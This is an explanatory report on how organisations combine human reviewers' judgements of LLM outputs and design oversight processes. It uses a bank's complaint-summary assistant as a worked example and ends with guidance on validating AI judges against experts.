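Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, advises most small and medium-sized firms to use the simplest rule and appoint a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" (*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?*, hamel.dev, 2025). This expert, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, can listen to colleagues but decides what counts as good. Reviewers then have no conflicts to settle, and arguments do not stall the work. If a firm thinks it needs five experts to judge one interaction, Husain suspects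 the product is trying to do too much.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev) says that one expert judges more consistently than several, and that an expert who has helped shape a system is more likely to approve it. That helps get a product released, but it is a drawback if the firm wants an independent review. The article also warns developers against taking the role themselves or giving it to a convenient substitute, such as their boss. It accepts that larger organisations and those that work across several fields or cultures may need more than one reviewer, and says they should then measure how far the reviewers agree.

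His evidence is his experience as a consultant, not a comparison of firms that used different rules. The main objection is that nobody may notice what the expert misses. If the bank appoints the handler and she does not think of phone calls as material, her verdicts will be consistent and the records will contain no disagreement to investigate. Appointing one expert may still be the best choice for a firm of ten people, because the realistic alternative is no expert review at all. The bank has a compliance officer and a lawyer because no single person knows everything its letters require. If it did appoint one expert, someone from another department could review a small sample each month without seeing the expert's verdicts.

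### Majority votes

Majority voting is still the most common way to settle disagreements when people label language data, according to an analysis cited in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026). The usual argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem. If reviewers judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

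Evidence from medicine gives some support for combining reviewers' judgements. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that pooling radiologists' independent judgements produced more correct detections and fewer false alarms. The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists.

But Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that the theorem treats all mistakes alike. Suppose each of four reviewers independently notices 40% of omissions and wrongly rejects 5% of sound summaries. If one summary in twenty has an omission, each reviewer is right about 92% of the time. The theorem therefore seems to support a majority vote, but a majority vote does badly here.

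| Rejections needed | Faulty summaries rejected | Sound summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 87% | 19% |
| Two of four | 52% | 1.4% |
| Three of four (a majority) | 18% | Under 0.1% |

A majority vote catches fewer than half as many omissions as one reviewer. Marshall and colleagues show that, for large groups, the share of votes needed to reject should lie between the false-alarm rate and the catch rate, here 5% and 40%. In a panel of four, a 30% threshold requires two votes to reject. This rule catches more omissions and raises fewer false alarms than a single reviewer.

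It would still accept the summary that omits the phone call, because only one person rejected it. The calculation assumes that all four reviewers are equally good at finding the fault, but at the bank the officer may be the only one looking for it.

### Vetoes for named risks

A veto lets one person reject a summary, but only over a risk that person is responsible for. The compliance officer could stop any summary that omits a sign of financial difficulty, and the lawyer could stop any sentence that admits liability. The bank should require the officer to point to the omitted passage in the letter, so that a colleague can check it. Without such limits, the bank would in effect be using the one-of-four rule and rejecting 19% of its sound summaries.

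A veto covers only the risks on the list. If nobody listed a customer's disability, reviewers decide by ordinary vote whether to accept a summary that omits it. The veto also has no effect when its holder misses the fault.

In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole systems. They propose a method for deciding whether a firm should use a generative AI system, and piloted parts of it at a global bank. The system must pass a threshold on every important measure, so good citations cannot make up for invented facts. They consider weighted averages suitable for ranking models but not for deciding whether a bank may rely on one. They expect firms that use this rule to reverse fewer approvals, but have not yet tested this.

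### Average scores and the size of the panel

An average score also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. In the EnterpriseVal pilot, two models drafted sections of credit memos. With equal weights, Llama 4 scored higher overall (2.59 against 2.45 for Gemini 2.5). When unsupported statements and citations counted for more, Gemini scored higher (2.62 against 2.37). Somebody has to choose the weights, preferably before seeing which model comes out ahead under them.

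An average does have one clear advantage, which is that individual reviewers' errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

reliability of the average = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer, such as the intraclass correlation (ICC), and k is the number of reviewers. With r = 0.30 and five reviewers, the result is 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68.

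| Reliability of one reviewer | Average of three | Average of five | Average of ten | Reviewers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 41 |

The values 0.30 and 0.09 are roughly the highest and lowest that Jafari and colleagues found for a single psychiatrist. Their published figures for the average of three psychiatrists match the formula, but this does not independently confirm the formula, because both sets of figures come from the same variances. The prediction for 41 psychiatrists also assumes that the other 38 would resemble the first three. An organisation is unlikely to hire 41 psychiatrists to score one criterion, so it would do better to rewrite or drop the criterion.

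An average score can be reliable even when it combines incompatible standards. One of the psychiatrists, C, usually gave a 2 for "boundaries" where A gave a 4. If a panel of 40 had 20 people who judged like A and 20 who judged like C, such responses would average about 3, and another panel with the same mix would give almost exactly the same score. But neither group would think the responses deserved a 3, and a panel with more people like A would score the same responses higher.

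Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. At the bank, adding twenty more handlers who skim the second page would make the average score more reliable but move it further from the officer's score of 2.

### A second reviewer who misses the same faults

Extra reviewers help less when they make the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 summaries were wrong and the handler caught 60% of them, which left 20 undetected. Suppose a second handler has the same catch rate and also reads all 1,000.

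| Overlap between their misses | Wrong summaries that both miss | Extra errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 12 |
| Second handler also misses three-quarters of what the first missed | 15 | 5 |
| Both miss the same ones | 20 | 0 |

At six minutes per summary, the second review takes 100 hours. That is about eight hours for each extra error caught if the two reviewers' misses are independent, or 20 hours if three-quarters of their misses overlap.

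*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) shows how many errors can remain after reviewers agree. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, section by section. They all agreed that 1,741 sections contained a factual claim to check. Of these, they agreed that six contained an error, disagreed about 402, and agreed that the rest had no error. GPT-5 then flagged 389 sections that none of the first reviewers had marked.

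Medical experts and fact-checkers judged the disputed and flagged sections and found errors in most of them. In about 70% of the comparisons between a first reviewer and a medical expert, the reviewer had accepted a section in which the expert found an error. The reverse happened in under 3%. These sections were already suspect, so the 70% is not an error rate for chatbot answers in general. The experts also read the comments about suspected errors before finalising their verdicts, which may have made them more likely to find errors.

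### Adjudication and discussion

Many organisations save money by sending only disputes to an adjudicator. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements between two annotators, and answers the two agreed on became the reference without further checks. At two stages of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher decided if they could not agree. At another stage, three workers voted, and the researcher settled the 152 of 3,600 cases (4.2%) in which all three differed.

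This is efficient, but nobody rechecks the agreed cases, which can also be wrong. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two reviewers rechecked labels that annotators had agreed on for Arabic posts about anxiety, and changed 23.5% of them. In the category for posts that fitted nowhere else, they changed 96 of 189. Most of these 96 changes followed from a rule about news reports, so they may reflect a clearer rule as much as careless annotators. The bank could guard against the same problem by sending its adjudicator some agreed cases along with the disputes, without telling her which are which.

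The adjudicator's verdict is also one person's judgement. When two medical experts adjudicated the same section in Cecil and Freedman's study, they agreed in 92 of 114 cases (81%). Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, partly because the experts found errors in nearly every section. For about one section in five, the final verdict would have depended on which expert adjudicated it.

The best evidence for discussion comes from cases where reviewers can look at the same thing again. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye damage, first alone and then in discussion. Working alone, each specialist found between 74% and 82% of the cases that their final consensus rated moderate or worse. A majority vote would have found 88%, and the remaining 12% were identified only in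 discussion. While discussing the photographs, the specialists recognised specks of dust that looked like disease and agreed on more precise boundaries between grades.

These figures are biased towards discussion because the consensus it produces is used as the correct answer. The specialists also discussed only the images they had disagreed on, so they did not catch any disease that all three had initially missed.

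Jafari and colleagues doubted that discussion would reconcile their psychiatrists, and warn that longer discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgement. The two studies are compatible because the psychiatrists differed in values, which are harder to reconcile through discussion than a factual question such as whether something is a speck of dust. At the bank, the officer can settle the dispute about the phone call by checking page two of the letter. If the dispute is about whether every summary must mention vulnerability, the bank should appoint someone to choose the policy and record the choice, instead of continuing the discussion until the handlers give in.

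### Weighting reviewers by their estimated accuracy

A bank might give more weight to reviewers who are usually right. To do this, it has to know who is usually right, and it often has no answer key. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating the truth and the reviewers' accuracy together, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces to a problem with patients' recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips, sets out the steps:

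1. Estimate the right answer for each case from everyone's verdicts.
2. Treat those answers as true and calculate each reviewer's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until a stopping rule is met, for example after a set number of rounds.

The method estimates separate error rates for different answers, so it can detect when a reviewer's rejections are reliable even if her acceptances are not. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five verdicts per item in which the method recovered 94.4% of the true labels, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote. Two of the twelve simulated reviewers were wrong more often than chance. Replacing these two with mediocre reviewers reduced the advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

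Dawid and Skene assume that, among items with the same true answer, reviewers make mistakes independently of one another. The bank's reviewers may break that assumption. Suppose the four of them judge 1,000 summaries. They all accept the 900 sound summaries and reject 50 that contain a wrong fee. The remaining 50 omit a sign of financial difficulty, and the officer rejects them while the other three accept them.

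If the calculation starts from the majority's verdicts, only the summaries with wrong fees count as faulty. The handler, the product manager and the lawyer then seem to have made no mistakes, and the officer to have raised 50 false alarms. Repeating the steps changes nothing. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) fairly calls this reliance on peer agreement "a popularity contest for labels". The officer was right about all 1,000 summaries, but the method ranks her last and accepts all 50 that she alone rejected.

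More summaries of the same kind would not help, because the three colleagues would keep missing the same fault. The bank would need to include some cases with known answers, including hardship cases, and estimate reviewers' accuracy separately for each kind of fault.

### Reporting the full spread

The bank can also keep all the verdicts, an approach some researchers call perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes its strong form as keeping the whole distribution of judgements without reducing it to one label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects to majority votes especially on questions with no universal answer, such as whether a text is toxic. That objection is weaker when reviewers disagree about a missing phone call, because they can check the letter.

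A count of three to one is not much use to a developer. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their professional approach beforehand and attaching it to their ratings. The bank might record that three reviewers accepted the output and the compliance officer rejected it because it omitted the lost job on page two, so that anyone who later asks why the bank overruled the officer can examine the objection.

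The customer still needs one letter, so the bank also needs a rule for what to do when reviewers disagree. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending such cases for closer review. If two people reviewed all 5,000 summaries a month and disagreed on 12%, as the handler and the officer did earlier, 600 cases a month would need this extra review. The bank might limit it to disagreements that could change the redress category.

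### EnterpriseVal's protocol and rare faults

Ali and colleagues combine several of these rules in one protocol. At least two practitioners grade each task without knowing whether a person or a model produced the work, and a third settles disagreements. A measure counts towards the decision on a system only if Cohen's kappa between the graders is at least 0.6. If kappa is lower, the firm revises the rubric and the graders start again.

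The protocol has sensible features, since a firm should not reject a system because of a criterion that its own graders cannot apply consistently. But the pilot did not test this part of the protocol, because it recorded neither sample sizes nor agreement between graders, and the graders were not always blind.

The kappa threshold is a problem when faults are rare, because kappa falls even if the graders are just as good. In the pilot, 3.2% of Llama 4's sentences and 1.6% of Gemini 2.5's had no support in the permitted sources. Suppose these are the true rates, and that two excellent graders, working independently, each catch 90% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flag 1% of supported ones.

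| Share of sentences without support | Kappa | Does the measure count? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3.2% (Llama 4) | 0.66 | Yes |
| 1.6% (Gemini 2.5) | 0.53 | No |

The measure would favour the model with more invented statements over the better one, and the firm would then rewrite a rubric that had nothing wrong with it. To pass the pilot's stricter threshold, a model had to keep unsupported sentences below 5%, but meeting that threshold makes the required kappa harder to reach.

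Small samples also make the result erratic. Under the protocol's formula, a firm would grade about 196 items for a measure like those in the pilot. At a rate of 1.6%, about three of them would be unsupported. If two graders each flag three sentences and agree on two, kappa is 0.66. If they agree on only one, it is 0.32. The uncertainty is large even for more common features. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts graded 60 items and reached a kappa of 0.69 on one criterion, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.85, so their true agreement could have been above or below 0.6.

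Agreement on faults can be reported separately from agreement on sound items, as *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* does for eye disease, but it would still depend on how rare the faults are. The two excellent graders' agreement on unsupported sentences would be about 68% for Llama 4 and 54% for Gemini.

A high kappa can also be misleading. Two graders who miss the same faults still agree, so the third has no disagreement to settle. Ali and colleagues' method lists a more direct measure, the share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch. This share does not depend on how rare real faults are, but the pilot did not measure it.

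## Which changes to the process make reviews more reliable?

If every reviewer misses a fault, no rule for combining their verdicts can catch it. To catch more faults, the bank has to change what reviewers see, what it asks them to do, or how much time it gives them.

Such changes can make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. If the bank replaces "Is this summary acceptable?" with "Are the fees correct?", two handlers will agree about nearly every summary, but both will pass the one that omits the call about the lost job.

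This has happened with language models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other about summaries but hardly changed their agreement with human experts (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight configurations of GPT-4o sort about 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister by topic. For 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one.

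People who see the same AI suggestion may likewise agree because it misled them all, as Beck and colleagues point out.

### Specific criteria in place of an overall score

When reviewers give an overall score, each must decide what matters. A specific criterion settles that in advance, which probably explains most of the near-perfect agreement in MKA. Judging criteria separately may also limit the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to judge one criterion at a time. A survey, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), reports that using separate tasks makes scores on different criteria less alike but costs more.

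*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of reviewing 300 answers that doctors or language models wrote to patients' questions. Six physicians rated some answers as a whole and, for others, rated up to six sentences one at a time.

| What physicians judged | Kappa, whole answer | Kappa, sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
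| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The figures are for Randolph's kappa, which assumes that reviewers choosing at random would pick each option equally often. It can therefore be high just because most sentences are correct. The comparison also measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody had planted known errors.

Bologna and colleagues suggest that judging single sentences works for factual claims but not for qualities that depend on the whole answer or on something missing. The earlier *LongEval* (2023) also found that reviewers agreed more about whether summaries were faithful to their source when they judged smaller pieces of text. At the bank, handlers could check fees this way but would not find the missing phone call, because the summary has no sentence about it to mark. To find it, they would have to start from the letter, list every contact and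 every sign of hardship, and look for each one in the summary.

Reviewing an answer sentence by sentence took an average of 460 seconds, compared with 239 for reviewing it as a whole. Rating three sentences gave similar results to rating six, with about half the effort. That may be enough to compare two systems, but not to approve a letter. If one sentence in an eight-sentence letter is wrong, a random sample of three will include it only 37.5% of the time.

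The pass-or-fail format may matter less than the wording. In *GENIE* (2021), yes-or-no questions and five-point scales gave similarly stable results from day to day.

### Practice cases discussed before scoring

If reviewers discuss a few cases first, they can find out that they disagree about whether the phone call is a material fact while the bank can still change the rubric. Practice doesn't guarantee close agreement, though. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rating conversations for conflict resolution and project management reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration. The three psychiatrists who practised together for 90 minutes agreed even less.

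Neither study had a comparison group that skipped the practice, so the benefit is unknown. A group may also agree because everyone has adopted the senior person's mistake. The bank can reduce that risk by using cases that someone has already checked against the letter, and by collecting each person's verdict before the discussion. A 90-minute session for eight reviewers takes 12 hours of staff time in total.

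### Hiding who or what produced the work

Reviewers may judge a text by what they expect of its author. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people read a description of a language model that matched, overstated or understated its ability, then completed three tasks with it. Before using the model, people who had read the overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the understated one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, although the description had no effect on the quality of the finished work.

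This is a good reason to hide version names when reviewers compare two versions of the assistant. It is weaker evidence for hiding whether a person or an AI wrote something, because the experiment did not test that. The participants were also rating a tool they had used rather than looking for errors.

The bank cannot hide AI authorship in the handlers' queue, because the assistant writes every summary. A test could include human-written summaries for comparison, but the bank would have to pay people to write them, and reviewers might still recognise the assistant's style.

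### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

A handler who chooses a redress category before seeing the assistant's proposal has to read the letter for herself. The bank can also record whether the proposal changed her choice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) lists measures that can be calculated from such records, including how often people switch to the AI's answer and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

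In the dermatology study, physicians recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, but when the AI contradicted a correct answer, they still abandoned it about a third of the time. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it can't show whether recording answers first helped. Two larger experiments have the same limitation.

### Two experiments on confirmation bias

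*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested whether extra help lets people judge an AI that knows more than they do. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right for 75% of the questions in both studies.

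In Study 1, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave an answer and a probability. Half then read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers. Everyone questioned the model freely and could revise their answer.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's initial answers would have scored 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant improvement overall. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. The arguments also made people more cautious. Their odds on the model's answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who had not read the arguments.

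In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may not have noticed the error. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or combined useful information from several replies.

The 106 freelancers in Study 2 had more time and better pay. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they recorded an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

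The list did not help. People who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. In the first wave of participants, those with the list scored slightly lower (72% against 74%), but the difference disappeared in the second wave. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even in the second wave, whose members earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for one of the AI's claims and so became more confident in its conclusion.

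A separate group of ten people researched the questions without any AI and scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Because the group was too small and not randomly assigned, its results can't show that seeing the AI's answer did harm, but they do show that some people could do well without it.

The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, so the bank's handlers might do better. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and concluded that people probably helped because they knew things the model did not. A handler who can open the call record has that kind of advantage.

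### Do explanations and source links help reviewers find errors?

Explanations should help reviewers if they expose bad reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. It cites a study of personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. In another study it cites, physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from explained advice on X-rays when the advice was correct.

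Source links can mislead reviewers in a similar way. This may have happened in the dermatology study, when physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer.

The evidence that explanations help people accept sound advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help people find errors. One plausible but untested way for the bank to help reviewers find omissions is to reverse the links and highlight passages of the letter that no sentence of the summary uses.

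### Known errors planted in the queue

Planting errors in known summaries lets the bank count the errors that reviewers miss. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Play Favorites* (2025), researchers mixed deliberately poor answers into the AI text that people were rating. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to give these answers low scores and had others redo their work. In the final data, accuracy on the planted answers was over 97%.

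That example illustrates good practice but doesn't test whether planting errors improves reviews. The figure also excludes raters who had repeatedly failed. Obvious errors mainly test attention. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most mistyped values but far fewer of those that broke the definitions, so a bank that planted only wrong digits would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

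Experts have to spend time preparing realistic errors. The bank must also use closed complaints and have its software remove them from the queue before anyone sends a letter.

### Limits on items per hour

Reviewers with too little time can't read the whole output, so limiting the pace of review is sensible, but the direct evidence for it is weak. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others, but total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other characteristics, slower people were more accurate and caught more wrong values, though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers did not assign anyone a pace, so the time spent may not explain these differences. Recchia and colleagues' Study 2 also shows that extra time can make people surer of a wrong answer.

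Gaube and colleagues warn that people are poor at staying vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting outputs quickly. If a bank lowers its review limit from 12 summaries an hour to 10, reviewing the summaries of 5,000 complaints takes 500 hours instead of 417.

### Making reviewers answerable for their decisions

Rewards for accuracy have had mixed results. A bonus made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and neither did the chance of a £6 bonus in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), however, a redesigned incentive scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI among 180 participants, so the design of a reward may matter more than whether one is offered.

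None of these experiments made reviewers explain their decisions to a manager. Requiring this could also make reviews less reliable, because people concerned about their image sometimes reject good AI advice. The bank should therefore count false alarms as well as misses.

Gaube and colleagues describe two further dangers. In a hiring example, two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might have left it to the other. An organisation may also blame a reviewer who had no power to prevent the harm. It can reasonably hold a handler responsible for reading the letter, but not for a defect in the assistant that she had already reported three months earlier.

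### Conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* combines many of these points in a framework from a 2025 research seminar. It divides oversight into monitoring, which has three conditions, and intervention, which has two. The table applies these conditions to the bank and adds evidence from the experiments.

| Condition | Question for the bank | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
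| Information is available | Can the handler open the letter and call record? | Proposed |
| Reviewers can detect it | Will she notice that the call is missing? | Partly tested: catch rates varied greatly with the type of error |
| Reviewers interpret it correctly | Does she know why a lost job matters? | Partly tested: arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong, but research questions did not |
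| Reviewers are able to act | May she change the category? | Proposed |
| Intervention is practical | Can she do so without much extra work? | Partly tested: people rejected fewer values when they had to supply a correction |

Gaube and colleagues also propose separate layers of oversight for individual outputs, patterns across many outputs, and compliance. They completed their planning template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which showed that people could use it and that it exposed unclear responsibilities. They did not measure whether organisations that follow the template catch more errors.

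### A review plan for the bank

In this example, 30 handlers are assumed to review the 5,000 summaries at six minutes per summary, which takes 500 hours a month. The numbers of cases below are based on judgement, and the hours exclude the time needed to prepare planted errors.

| Step | Who does it | Cases a month | Extra hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every summary and category before the bank replies | Handlers | 5,000 | 0 | Judgement: later checks come too late to prevent harm |
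| Choose a category from the letter before seeing the assistant's work | Handlers, in a random half of cases | 2,500 | 42, at one minute each | Judgement: existing studies do not isolate the benefit |
| Check each rejection, label the fault and correct it | A second handler | About 340 | 34 | Evidence: people reject less when they must supply the correction |
| Review old summaries with planted errors, mixed with sound ones | Handlers, who do not know which they are | 60 faulty, 60 sound | 12 | Evidence: catch rates differ by type of error |
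| Audit accepted summaries | Two experienced handlers from other teams | 200 | 30, at nine minutes each | Judgement, in line with NIST's advice on independence |
| Review some audited cases again, separately | Compliance officer and lawyer | 40 each | 12 | Judgement: they may notice different faults |

The extra work takes 130 hours a month, about a quarter of the original 500. The product manager sees the results but does not judge the summaries, because her costs depend on the assistant.

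Auditors first read the letter, list the material facts, and choose a category. Then they see the assistant's original text and answer specific questions, such as whether the text mentions every contact and every sign of hardship. They see the handler's verdict only after recording their own. All reviewers discuss ten checked cases before the plan starts.

The bank draws the audit cases at random instead of by the assistant's confidence score. In Yorke's experiment, the same score threshold would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs to human review, depending on the configuration. Most cases have only one auditor because the main purpose is to estimate an error rate. If 3% of accepted summaries are faulty, 200 cases read once each give a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If four people read each of 50 cases, which also takes 200 readings, the standard error would be about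 2.4 points even if they never made a mistake. *GENIE* also found more stable results with one label per item than with several.

For each case the bank records:

- the letter, the assistant's original text and the version that produced it;
- the handler's first category, where she recorded one, and her final decision;
- the verdict on each criterion, the type of any fault and the time taken;
- whether the case was planted.

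To estimate misses, the bank takes the number of real errors that handlers caught and divides it by their catch rate on planted errors of the same type. The figures here are invented.

| Type of error | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fee | 18 of 20 | 72 | 80 | 8 |
| Wrong category | 12 of 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Omission | 6 of 20 | 48 | 160 | 112 |
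| All | 36 of 60 | 150 | 290 | 140 |

Using the overall catch rate of 60% would give only 100 misses, because omissions make up a larger share of real errors than of planted ones. The estimate for omissions is also very uncertain. With six of 20 planted omissions caught, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%, which means between 44 and 283 missed omissions. The bank should therefore combine several months of results before drawing conclusions. Each handler sees only about two planted errors a month, which is far too few to judge her individually.

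The audit is a check that does not depend on planted errors. If handlers missed 140 errors among about 4,660 accepted summaries, the auditors should find around six in their sample of 200. If they repeatedly find many more, the planted errors are probably easier to spot than the real ones. The auditors can miss errors too, so the bank also plants a few in their sample.

The bank can use the same planted errors to test whether choosing a category first helps. It needs about 150 planted errors in each half of the cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. At 60 planted errors a month, that would take about five months.

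Finally, the compliance officer needs the power to act on the results. The bank could let her withdraw the assistant from hardship cases if an audit finds 12 or more faulty summaries, though this threshold is a matter of judgement. If the true fault rate is 3%, an audit would find that many by chance in only about one month in fifty.

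## Which reviews can an AI judge take over?

The bank's review plan takes about 630 hours of staff time a month, most of it spent comparing summaries with letters. An AI judge could make the same comparison for all 5,000 complaints. Before handing over any of this work, the bank needs to know how often the judge agrees with the bank's experts on each question.

### How to build and check an AI judge

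An AI judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt that sets out the rubric. The bank could build one in five steps:

1. Experts review a few hundred old summaries and record a verdict and a reason for each.
2. A developer turns the reasons into specific questions, such as "Does the summary mention every time the customer contacted the bank?", and the experts correct the wording.
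3. The judge receives the letter, the summary and one question, and returns a verdict with a reason.
4. The developer compares these verdicts with the experts' on half of the summaries and adjusts the prompt where they differ.
5. The bank tests the finished judge on the other half, which nobody used for adjustments.

The last step matters because a developer can keep rewording a prompt until it works on the cases she already has. The bank should count misses and false alarms separately for each type of fault, and the test needs plenty of faulty summaries. If the judge catches 16 of 20 omissions, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. The bank also needs to know how often its experts agree with one another, because no judge can agree with two people who contradict each other.

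Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, built judges in a similar way at the software company Workday. A language model drafted yes-or-no questions from the instructions of two simulated human-resources applications, and experts checked that the questions were measurable. Shergadwala left out every rule that applies only under a condition. Suppose the bank's rule is "mention hardship if the customer reports any", and a summary mentions none. A judge given only the summary can't determine whether the assistant broke the rule or the customer reported no hardship, so the bank's judge needs the letter as well.

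### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of GPT-4's judgements with those of professionals. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better of two AI answers to 25 requests from their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers.

When prompted to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Without that instruction, the figures were 64% and 60%. Choosing at random would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

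The experts' and GPT-4's reasons differed more than these percentages show. Experts rejected answers that they considered wrong or harmful, while GPT-4 often overlooked the problem and repeated details from the answer. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas the experts preferred short answers that a client could follow. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but the bank could usefully compare its own experts' reasons with an AI judge's in the same way.

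### Two judges can share the same preferences

Newer AI judges also disagree with experts. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing papers on AI to compare drafts of literature reviews, some written by people and the rest by nine AI systems. Each expert saw two unlabelled drafts on a familiar topic and, for each of five criteria, chose a winner, a tie or "both bad". The language model Qwen3-235B then judged 500 of these comparisons, and the researchers measured its agreement with a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

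| Criterion | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

The first column gives half credit when the expert chose no winner, so small differences between columns mean little. But on coverage and overall usefulness, experts agreed with one another far more often than the judge agreed with them. The two AI judges agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time on every criterion, which suggests that they shared preferences the experts did not have. A bank that treated agreement between two AI judges as confirmation could be badly misled.

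The evidence is less clear for support and research suggestions, where the experts had little consensus for a judge to match. Zhao and colleagues write that experts agreed more than judges did on structure and suggestions, but their published figures show the opposite.

The judge differed most from the experts on the human-written drafts. Experts ranked these first of the ten sources for overall usefulness, and the judge ranked them eighth. Without the human drafts, the published ratings from the experts and the judge put the nine AI systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The judge was often wrong about individual comparisons, but its errors largely cancelled out over hundreds of them.

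This suggests that the bank could use an AI judge to compare versions of its assistant, but not to compare the assistant's summaries with those written by handlers. Comparing versions may still be difficult, because successive versions may be closer in quality than the nine systems, which varied greatly.

Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by showing it similar earlier comparisons, the experts' verdicts on them, and research suggestions from human drafts. Its rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.467 to 0.792 for overall usefulness, but only from 0.552 to 0.576 for coverage. They recommend using the improved judge during development and to decide what experts should look at, but not to replace expert review.

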